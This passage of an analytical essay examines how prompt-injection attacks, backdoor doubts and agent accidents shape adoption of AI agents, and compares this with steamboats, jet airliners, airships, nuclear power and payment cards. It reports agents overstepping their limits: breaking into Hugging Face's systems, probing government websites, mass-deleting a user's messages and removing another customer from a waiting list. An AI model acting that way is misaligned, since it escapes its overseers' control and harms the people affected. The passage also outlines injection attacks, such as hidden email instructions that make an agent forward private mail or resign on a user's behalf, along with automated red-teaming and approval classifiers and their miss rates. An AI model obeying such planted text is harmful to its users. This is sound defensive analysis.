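In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner told companies that their security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. These browsers have an assistant that can summarise web pages and carry out tasks on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, prompt injection was only one of the firm's reasons. Gartner also feared that agents would reason badly, make expensive mistakes when buying things, or give away passwords on fake websites, and that employees might have the browser complete their security training for them.

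A company that followed this advice therefore guarded against ordinary errors as well as attacks. Some readers also received a milder version of the advice. The University of Hong Kong's *Gartner* (2025), a notice from its data protection office, repeated the headline about blocking AI browsers, but added that Gartner advised thorough risk assessments and strict policies, both of which an organisation could adopt without blocking anything.

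Several employers went further and restricted OpenClaw, an agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that acts on its user's behalf without being prompted. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reports that Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his start-up to keep the agent off company hardware, and that an executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security company's summary of the enthusiasm for the agent, which mentions developers building websites from their phones.

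Grad sent his warning on 26 January 2026, before any of his staff had installed OpenClaw, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Three days later, an employee at another technology company, Valere, mentioned OpenClaw, and the company banned it. Valere's chief executive feared that access to one developer's machine could extend to cloud services and clients' data. In February, the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). These employers worried about leaks and unpredictable behaviour as well as tampering, so we can't attribute the bans to integrity attacks alone.

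China restricted the OpenClaw agent after many people had already started using it. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some bans also covered personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

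Chinese officials don't seem to have expected everyone to stop using OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes a surge in adoption before the notices, and reports that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines for the agent, which would have been of little use if nobody was going to run it. Use could also fall in state offices while rising in the country as a whole, since a bank clerk could obey the ban at work and use OpenClaw at home.

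A ban may not cover a whole company. In late February, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, said OpenClaw had started mass-deleting her messages while she was trying it out. This was an accident, not an attack. The Meta executive's warning may not have applied to Yue or her computer, but it evidently hadn't deterred everyone at Meta from using the product.

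### Delaying riskier uses

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, to give an agent more access and independence in stages, and to take some away if it fails. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than handing it to an agent.

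One example in the guidance closely resembles the building firm's case. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Under the guidance, the firm might first let its agent file invoices, then let it prepare payments, and allow it to make small payments only after testing it at both earlier stages.

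Some organisations had already gone well beyond using agents for low-risk tasks. According to the guidance, agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. The agencies didn't call for a halt. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their security, starting with lower-risk uses of agents. The guidance is not legally binding, and its publication doesn't show how many organisations slowed down because of it.

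A small study gives some idea of how banks delay using AI. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, interviewed four people at banks and two consultants about AI that helps security staff collect and interpret information on possible attackers. They also collected 14 survey responses, eight from people in finance. Interviewees said that banks tested AI products but kept them out of daily work, where analysts still relied on fixed rules. Banks often got AI features bundled with other software and left them switched off.

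Seven of the 14 survey respondents called trust in AI's recommendations a major challenge, and four more called it a significant one. Their concerns included explainability as well as attacks. One security officer said auditors would not accept a conclusion his team couldn't explain, and another interviewee said people stopped paying attention to alerts they didn't understand. But one team leader said his team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against data poisoning and model manipulation. He directly linked the possibility of tampering to a decision to wait, though he was describing only one team.

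The study's figures on AI use are confusing. Its abstract says that 57.1% of respondents used AI infrequently, but its results say that 57.1% used it every day. According to the results, this daily use wasn't tied to threat intelligence, so respondents may have used AI for other security work but not for threat intelligence. The abstract and the results also give different figures for how many respondents had directly encountered attacks on AI (28.6% or 35.7%), but with 14 respondents, that is a difference of one person.

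Karaosman and colleagues carried out the interviews in early 2025, so these banks may have changed their approach since then. They also found that employees used public chatbots despite their employers' restrictions, so staff may already be using chatbots at banks that are officially waiting.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An organisation can also keep an agent but make it less useful to an attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following within one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

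Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains hidden instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. An unrestricted assistant reads the spam, has access to the inbox and can send messages, so the attack can succeed. Taking away any one of these abilities breaks the chain:

| What the assistant gives up | How it then works | What the hidden instructions can still do |
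|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads email only from trusted senders | Nothing, unless they arrive from a trusted sender |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without the real inbox | Make it send a message, but without private emails |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Make it draft the message, but not send it to the attacker unless the person approves |

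The first option is vulnerable because even trusted senders can deliver malicious instructions. A thief can take over a friend's email account, and Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word showed that hidden instructions can spread between documents, so an honest colleague could unknowingly pass them on. The second option is safer, but the assistant can do little to manage the inbox without seeing it.

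The third option would suit the building firm. Suppose its agent can pay only suppliers on a list that the bookkeeper controls, and she pays the other 5% of invoices by hand. The firm's average gain falls from £5 to £4.75 per invoice, but the agent can no longer pay a false invoice from an invented supplier. Without this limit, if one invoice in 2,000 were an attack, and 1% of attacks succeeded and took £100,000 each, the firm would lose an average of 50p per invoice. The limit would therefore save about twice as much as it cost, provided the agent couldn't edit the list.

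Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes, and that planted text can still put false information into its answers. An assistant that can't send anything to a stranger could still leave an urgent message out of its summary. Meta also admits that a person may blindly approve a dangerous action, and that the rule fits badly with agents that work in the background, because stopping for approval disrupts them.

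Few agents seem to follow the rule by default. Nearly all of the 100 that Neelou and colleagues reviewed would break it unless the customer supervised or restricted them. Vendors advise customers to set limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take, and recommends that security teams check whom the agent is acting for and limit its tasks.

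### Adding human approval, then automating it

The joint government guidance recommends that a person approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators decide which actions count as high-impact. If the agent made that decision, an attacker could manipulate it into classifying a £9,500 payment as routine.

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission every time it needed to write a file or run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many customers found this tiresome and weakened the check, but kept using the agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in languages such as Python, which has much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was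 growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, became the default for individual and team plans in August. This was almost the opposite of Gartner's advice eight months earlier. The change removed a human check for users who had read each approval request carefully, but it added a check for those who had turned the requests off, because auto mode ignores the broadest rules users have written for themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

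The change also saved users the time they had spent reading requests, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier needs. The checking term *c* in the expected-gain formula therefore fell close to zero for these actions. This could encourage people to use the agent more even if they trusted it no more than before.

Anthropic knew that the classifier would miss some attacks. In a test by the company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky their work was,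 and an AI model graded the harm.

Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, users of Claude Code's auto mode submitted about 25% more sets of code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose as examples: Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health. Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers tired of approving commands had begun to bypass the checks entirely. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees.

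Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wanted more independent evidence that it could stop prompt injection. He planned to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is closer to Meta's approach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic gave large organisations more time to decide. In August, it left auto mode optional for enterprise customers and said it planned to make the mode their default within about a month. On 22 October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on smaller plans, but was still promising to email enterprise administrators before changing their default.

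### Continuing with a known weakness

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, and people quickly showed that they could manipulate it. Fortune (2025) described an attack in which a button on a web page secretly copied text to the user's clipboard. In December, it reported that researchers had changed the agent's behaviour with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

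OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said it expected to work on the problem for years, but it continued to offer the agent.

The same post describes an attack that OpenAI discovered itself. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf.

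OpenAI found such attacks by training a language model to look for them. The model proposes an attack and runs it in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the target agent would reason and act. The model then revises the attack and tries again. It has an advantage over criminals because it can see the target's private reasoning. After finding a new class of attacks this way, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

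OpenAI accepted the remaining risk but limited what the agent can do on its own. Users can run the agent in a "logged-out mode", in which it can't use their accounts, and the agent is designed to ask before it buys something or sends an email. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because a request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

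OpenAI might accept more risk from prompt injection than Atlas users would if they could measure it. The company gains when people use Atlas, while a user whose agent sends money to a thief may bear most of the loss. OpenAI does have a reputation to protect, however, and it evidently spends money on finding attacks. Comparing prompt injection to scams makes OpenAI's decision sound reasonable, since people still use email although nobody has eliminated fraud, but the comparison largely leaves out who bears the losses.

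### How doubt alone can limit use

An attacker can sometimes stop people from using a system without successfully attacking it. Suppose the building firm gains £5 per payment from a sound agent but would lose an average of £500 per payment from one with a planted backdoor. The director can't tell which kind he has. If he thinks the chance of a backdoor is more than about 1%, he should stop using the agent, even though it is probably sound.

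Now suppose he starts with a suspicion of only 0.1%, and then receives an anonymous email claiming that his agent has a backdoor. Real saboteurs usually prefer secrecy, so perhaps one in five would send such an email. Hoaxers send one to 1% of the firms whose agents are sound. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that his agent has a backdoor is now

(0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 2%

The email is about 98% likely to be a hoax, but it still gives him good reason to switch the agent off. Testing the agent on old invoices would hardly help, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

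Hoaxes become less convincing if too many people send them. If hoaxers emailed one sound firm in five, the message would be equally common at firms with and without a backdoor, and the director's suspicion should stay at 0.1%. An attacker who demonstrated a real backdoor in another firm's copy of the agent would be much more convincing. The director could guard against both by limiting what the agent can pay. If a backdoor could cost him only £50 per payment, he could tolerate a 9% chance of one.

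The best-known example of this kind of doubt comes from sabotage of ordinary industrial software. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators readings from normal operation. David Sanger reported in the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) that the attackers hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. He also reported that international inspectors had heard that Iran distrusted its instruments so much that it had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

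If that account is right, the Iranians kept their instruments but collected the same information a second time. An army could face a similar choice if an enemy once fooled its vehicle-recognition software. It might keep the software and have soldiers confirm every identification, but it would then lose much of the speed that made the software worth having. The enemy would benefit from this even if it never fooled the software again.

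### Pauses after agents' own actions

The most drastic decisions of 2026 did not follow tampering. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported another pause, after agents had probed US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) added that the company had dropped its plan for an October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

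These agents resemble the one that approved its own £20,000 payment, because no outsider had told them to exceed their authority. OpenAI responded with two pauses that delayed new models, but it began releasing GPT-6 Astra between them. The pauses therefore affected the models customers would get next more than the ones they were already using.

OpenAI may have reacted more strongly to these incidents than to prompt injection because it was directly responsible for them. When a thief tricks a customer's agent, the developer can blame the thief. Agents that exceed their authority are also harder to contain. The Rule of Two works only if an agent can't get around the limits its owner sets, and an agent that gets into forbidden systems may also get around a list of approved suppliers.

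Smaller incidents have had milder consequences. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The agency repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but didn't call for the agent's withdrawal. The scale of the harm may matter more than whether an attacker or the agent was to blame.

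### How to measure the effect of an attack on use

None of these cases shows how much an attack alone changed people's use of AI. Employers banned OpenClaw for several reasons, and Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code while also releasing better models. AI use was also growing quickly throughout this period, which can hide a drop caused by attacks.

Use of an AI agent can grow after a reported attack and still be lower than it would have been without the report. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions a week with a browser agent when a newspaper reports an attack on it, and 110,000 a week two months later. If a similar agent that wasn't in the news grew from 100,000 sessions to 125,000 over the same two months, the report may have reduced the first agent's use by about 15,000 sessions a week. This comparison works only if the two agents would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and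 if readers of the report didn't become warier of both or switch from one to the other.

An experiment could avoid these problems. A large company whose staff already use an agent could randomly divide 3,000 of them into three groups. One group would read about a real attack that cost another company £10,000, the second about an accidental error that cost the same amount, and the third an unrelated notice of the same length. The company would give all three groups the same protection and record what they did with the agent over the next few months.

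The company would need to record more than the number of sessions, because employees who read about the attack might use the agent just as often but stop letting it open email from strangers, or start reading its requests before approving them. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people react differently to an attack than to an accident that caused the same loss. If the two groups behaved alike, the size of the loss would probably matter more to them than its cause. The company could also see how long any caution lasted by checking whether the groups still differed after several months without another incident.

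## Earlier technologies with recurring accidents

An accident can affect a technology's use for decades, and AI agents have not been in use that long. Steamboats, jet airliners, passenger airships and nuclear reactors have longer records. All four had accidents that killed people or frightened the public, but steamboat traffic kept growing, jets spread under new makers, airships disappeared, and nuclear power survived in some countries and not in others. To look for reasons, one can compare how often each technology failed, whom it harmed, whether anyone found the cause, what people could use instead, who could impose a safety standard, and what happened to its use.

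### Steamboats

By 1826, 41% of the steamboats ever built had been lost, according to a calculation in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The most feared accident was a boiler explosion. One near Cincinnati in April 1838 killed 151 people.

The historian John G. Burke gave a well-known account of these explosions in a 1966 article, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". In his view, leaving safety to the owners failed, and public anger and scientific advice then led Congress to regulate a private industry in detail for the first time. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested whether the unregulated system was really failing. They used estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on America's western rivers, and a corrected list of explosions. Multiplying their yearly rates by the distances gives these totals,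 where a person-mile is one person travelling one mile:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 2.3 | 22.0 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1858–60 (three years) | 18 | 346 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

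Between the late 1820s and 1848–52, steamboat explosions per mile fell by almost four-fifths. But people travelled 19 times as far, so the number of explosions quadrupled. Each explosion also killed more people, partly because boats had become larger and more crowded, so total deaths rose tenfold. Owners could truthfully say that steamboats were getting safer even as newspapers correctly reported more deaths than ever. Similarly, the error rate of AI systems could be falling even though the number of court cases over invented citations is growing.

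Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. Explosions per mile were more than halved from the five years before the law to the five years after. But Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect once they allowed for the existing downward trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were.

The law's design makes this result unsurprising. Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and “The Democracy”* that owners paid inspectors $5 to certify that a boiler was sound, but the law didn't define "sound". Because boats passed through many districts, owners could choose the most lenient inspector. Anderson saw the same weakness in the Common Criteria, where vendors pay the evaluators of their own products. The threat of punishment didn't help much. The law made captains, engineers and pilots liable for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, but juries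 were reluctant to convict. In ten years, the government brought only 18 prosecutions under the law. Nine led to convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

By then, researchers understood much of the problem. Between 1831 and 1836, a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

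Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so when a boat stopped, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In the years just before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump, known to boatmen as the "doctor", that kept working at the dock.

A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Langlois and colleagues estimate that after this law, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than the trend would have predicted, and deaths per mile about 83% lower. Their projection from the years before the law gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860,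 but only 47 occurred. The gap narrowed over time, and in 1860 the projection was ten explosions and six occurred. The law may therefore have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway. The new pumps and better gauges spread at about the same time, so they may explain part of the drop.

The official figures looked even better. Mashaw quotes a government report that counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after, a fall of 80%. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving it to correct for this reduces the fall to 60%. The five years after the law were also lucky, since explosions killed more people in the next three. By 1858, Scientific American's *Burning of Steamboats* complained that steamboat accidents were becoming as common as before the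 law. However, explosions still killed less than half as many people per mile travelled as they had before it.

People kept travelling by steamboat despite the accidents. Explosions killed more people in 1838 than in any other year in the data, but people travelled 19% further by steamboat the next year. Stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were probably more dangerous, and steamboats were the only fast way to make many journeys in the American interior. Kuenker's dissertation on steamboat and railway disasters describes how Americans adapted to the new dangers while relying on the machines more and more. Most steamboat passengers later switched to railways because trains were faster.

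### The Comet and jet travel

The first jet airliner, the British-built de Havilland Comet, began carrying paying passengers on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up near Calcutta, killing 43 people. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, the court of inquiry concluded that either violent gusts or the pilot's handling had overstressed the aircraft in a thunderstorm.

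On 10 January 1954, another Comet fell into the sea near Elba, killing 35 people. It was the fourth Comet lost in just over fourteen months, according to This Day in Aviation, a website on aviation history. The airline, BOAC, grounded the rest. De Havilland's engineers didn't know the cause, so they recommended more than 60 modifications to parts that looked weak. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up in the air near Naples, the third to do so, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, without which it couldn't carry passengers.

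Investigators recovered most of the Elba wreckage from the seabed. As the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes, they also put the body of another Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a flight. They repeated this to imitate years of service. The tests showed that the cabin could fail from metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress, after about 1,000 flights, fewer than the 1,290 made by the aircraft lost near Elba.

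The Comet's record of safe flights was misleading in a way that even NASA's was not, because each flight weakened the cabin a little and made the next one more dangerous. In February 1955, a minister told Parliament that fatigue had caused the Elba crash, but that the inquiry could give no definite answer about the Naples crash because nobody had been able to recover the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

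The 60 modifications failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's first fix for Copilot. In both cases, engineers removed the weaknesses they could see and put the product back into use while the underlying fault remained. The British government could ground every Comet at once, and airlines could go back to propeller aircraft while investigators worked, but no government has comparable control over the use of AI agents.

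De Havilland redesigned the Comet, and in October 1958 BOAC used it for the first transatlantic jet service. Pan American followed within weeks with the Boeing 707, which carried far more passengers. Passengers and airlines still accepted jets, but they moved away from the Comet. Airlines bought hundreds of 707s and Douglas DC-8s, while de Havilland built just over a hundred Comets of all types. The crashes delayed the company by four years and probably lost it much of its lead, although the 707 might have outsold the Comet anyway.

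Later crashes hardly reduced demand even for the airline involved. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, so some people argued that the fear of losing customers would keep airlines careful. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand otherwise expected. It found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage) put the temporary loss in that study at about 15% of one month's revenue, or 1.25% of a year's. The airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value, very little compared with the total harm a crash does to society.

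Passengers may have had good reason to react so little. Suppose two airlines fly equally often, one has a fatal crash every 5 million flights and the other every 10 million, and you don't know which is which. If one of them crashes, the chance that it is the more dangerous airline rises from a half to two-thirds. But your estimate of the risk on its next flight rises only from about 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 6 million, which is hardly enough to justify a longer journey with another airline.

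The airline evidence suggests that losing customers is a weak incentive for a company whose failures are rare and paid for by its insurer. It doesn't show that AI users ignore errors. AI errors are far more common than crashes, and a user may have seen only a few dozen answers, so the user can learn much more from one bad error than a passenger can from one crash.

### Passenger airships

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Thirty-six people died, including one on the ground, and 62 of the 97 on board survived. Its predecessor, *Graf Zeppelin*, had flown more than a million miles without a passenger death, but that airship never carried paying passengers again.

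The *Hindenburg* used hydrogen for lift, and the gas fed the fire that destroyed it. Investigators suspected that a static spark had ignited leaking hydrogen, though people still dispute the details. The obvious remedy was helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled almost the entire supply. Congress allowed some exports after the accident, but in 1938 the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release helium to Nazi Germany, partly because of its possible military use, so the airship company couldn't make the switch.

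The *Hindenburg* fire ended the transatlantic airship passenger service in May 1937. Aeroplanes can't explain why it stopped, because they were not yet carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic. Two years later, Pan American began flying passengers across in flying boats, which took about a day, while the *Hindenburg* had usually taken between two and three. Companies then had little reason to start the airship service again.

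Events after the Second World War support this view. Helium was easier to get and engineers knew how to build large airships, but no company revived long-distance passenger services. The US Navy flew helium airships until 1962, mainly for patrols, where staying in the air for days mattered more than speed. If fear of another *Hindenburg* had been the main obstacle, helium should have done more to bring passenger airships back.

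Earlier accidents had also affected countries differently. In October 1930, the British airship R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people. Britain scrapped its other large airship, R100, which had crossed the Atlantic safely that summer. Germany continued with airships. It had a successful passenger airship and a company that depended on building more.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and a valve stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear health effects on people nearby.

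*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) uses the accident to illustrate how a single failure can harden scepticism and slow later adoption. It reports that opposition to nuclear power rose steadily afterwards and that public opinion took more than forty years to recover.

American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973 but only two in 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs rose. After the accident, they ordered no reactors for almost three decades. The accident can't have caused the earlier fall in orders, but it may have helped to prevent a recovery, and the stricter rules that followed made some plants more expensive.

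Use also rose while new orders fell. American reactors produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979, because utilities finished many plants they had already started. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. Electricity output alone would have made the industry look like it was thriving in the 1980s.

In 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. Design flaws had made a sudden power surge possible, and the operators didn't know how dangerous the flaws were. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Ukraine, which was short of energy, kept another reactor running at the Chernobyl site until December 2000.

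After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where a tsunami knocked out the backup generators, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more imported gas, oil and coal. It has since restarted more than a dozen. Germany had suffered no such accident, but it closed eight reactors in 2011 and its last three in 2023. A country's response evidently depended on more than how close the accident was or how much harm it did.

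### What separates continuation, repair and abandonment

The answers to the six questions look like this:

| | Steamboats | Comet | Airships | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Several explosions in most years | Three break-ups in a year | Four of the largest ships lost in seven years | A few major accidents in decades |
| People harmed | Passengers and crew | Passengers and crew | Mostly passengers and crew | Workers and neighbours |
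| Cause | Partly known by 1836 | Known within a year of the second break-up | Burning hydrogen, source of the spark disputed | Known |
| Substitute | Slower or more dangerous travel | Propeller aircraft, then other jets | Ocean liners, then aeroplanes | Other fuels, at a cost that varied by country |
| Who could impose a standard | Congress | The British government | National governments | National regulators |
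| Use | Kept growing | Moved to other jets | Ended | Varied by country |

People did not abandon technologies according to how many deaths they caused. Boiler explosions killed 899 people on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, yet people travelled a third further there in 1852 than in 1848. The *Hindenburg* disaster killed 36 people, and the airship's owners never resumed the service.

Differences in the available substitutes fit the outcomes better. Steamboat passengers had poor alternatives and kept using the boats, while airship passengers could take an ocean liner and, soon, an aeroplane. In the expected-gain formula, a better substitute lowers *v*, the saving from a correct result, even if the tool has not become more dangerous.

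This explanation is easy to fit to any case in hindsight, because almost everything has a substitute at some price. Germany and France both had other ways to make electricity, but only Germany gave up its reactors. Politics mattered too, perhaps especially because a nuclear accident can harm neighbours who, unlike steamboat passengers, never chose to take the risk.

Preventing repeat accidents seems to require understanding the cause and having someone who can make everyone apply the remedy. Between 1836 and 1852, American researchers understood boilers much better than most owners did, but nobody made the owners act on that knowledge. In early 1954, de Havilland could modify every Comet but didn't know what to modify. An AI agent's vendor can often change every customer's copy within days, which gives it more power than steamboat inspectors had. But researchers only partly understand why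 models follow planted instructions, and they have no complete remedy.

Owners may also welcome a standard once it exists. Steamboat inspectors reported that owners of boats not covered by the 1852 law were asking for inspections. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any of them could have turned the public and regulators against them all. An AI company has less reason to do this if customers disappointed with one product switch to a rival's.

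Jet travel continued after the Comet was grounded, which shows that people can abandon a product without abandoning the technology. Similarly, the employers who banned OpenClaw gave up one agent, and many of their staff probably went on using others, so these bans don't amount to a retreat from AI.

The cost of stopping also matters. A utility that has spent billions on a half-built reactor has good reason to finish it, while a company can cancel most chatbot subscriptions within a year. If accidents deter people from using AI, its use should therefore fall sooner than nuclear output did. It may fall more slowly where a tool is built into a larger system, like the sepsis model in hospitals' record systems.

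### The limits of these comparisons

Four cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when there are more possible explanations than cases. All four are also famous. Historians write about disasters and the reforms that followed, but rarely about a machine that a few factories tried, found unreliable and sold for scrap. A fair test would start with a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew what became of them.

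Using steamboats as the example also makes reform look more likely than it was. Boilers on land kept exploding in Britain, but the government chose not to inspect them regularly (Bartrip, 1980, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*), even though the danger was similar and British engineers were among the best in the world.

Accidents with these older machines were also much easier to see than most AI errors. A burst boiler killed people in front of a crowd at the dock, and newspapers printed the number of dead, though their counts and the inspectors' differed by a factor of nearly two. A misread invoice or a wrong answer that someone believed may never appear in any count. AI companies may therefore face less pressure to repair or withdraw their products than steamboat owners did. But a visible and shocking AI error could provoke a response out of proportion to the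 harm that AI usually does.

Finally, the physical causes of these accidents stayed the same after engineers found them. Metal fatigue cracked cabins in 1960 in the same way as in 1954, so manufacturers could test for it and design aircraft to withstand it. Some AI errors are also stable, as when a model always misreads a certain kind of handwriting. Others change whenever a vendor releases a new model, so a test that was adequate for one version may miss the faults of the next. When someone is deliberately trying to make the system fail, fixing one weakness may only lead them to look for another.

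## Earlier technologies under constant attack

Payment cards, email, telephones, voting machines and personal computers have all faced attackers who adapt to each repair. When British banks made cards harder to copy, for example, thieves began using stolen card numbers online instead. De Havilland did not have this problem when it strengthened the cabin of its Comet airliner, because nobody was looking for another way to break it. Cards, email and personal computers spread despite the attacks. People kept their telephones but stopped answering calls from strangers, and several governments gave up paperless voting machines although nobody had proved that tampering had changed an election.

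### Payment cards

Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). Card transactions totalled $51.92 trillion that year, so fraud took only 6.43 cents of every $100. In Britain, fraud losses fell from about 8.4p per £100 of card spending in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, calculated from figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Total losses fell only slightly, from £618 million to £595 million, but card spending grew by about 40%.

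The average British card fraud in 2025 cost £158. Suppose a shopper values her card's convenience at £30 a year and faces a 5% chance each year that someone will misuse it. Her expected loss is £7.90, so the card is worth having even if nobody refunds her. If thieves could take £5,000 each time, her expected loss would be £250 and she would do better to carry cash. Spending limits, fraud checks and the bank's power to cancel a card keep her expected loss closer to £7.90.

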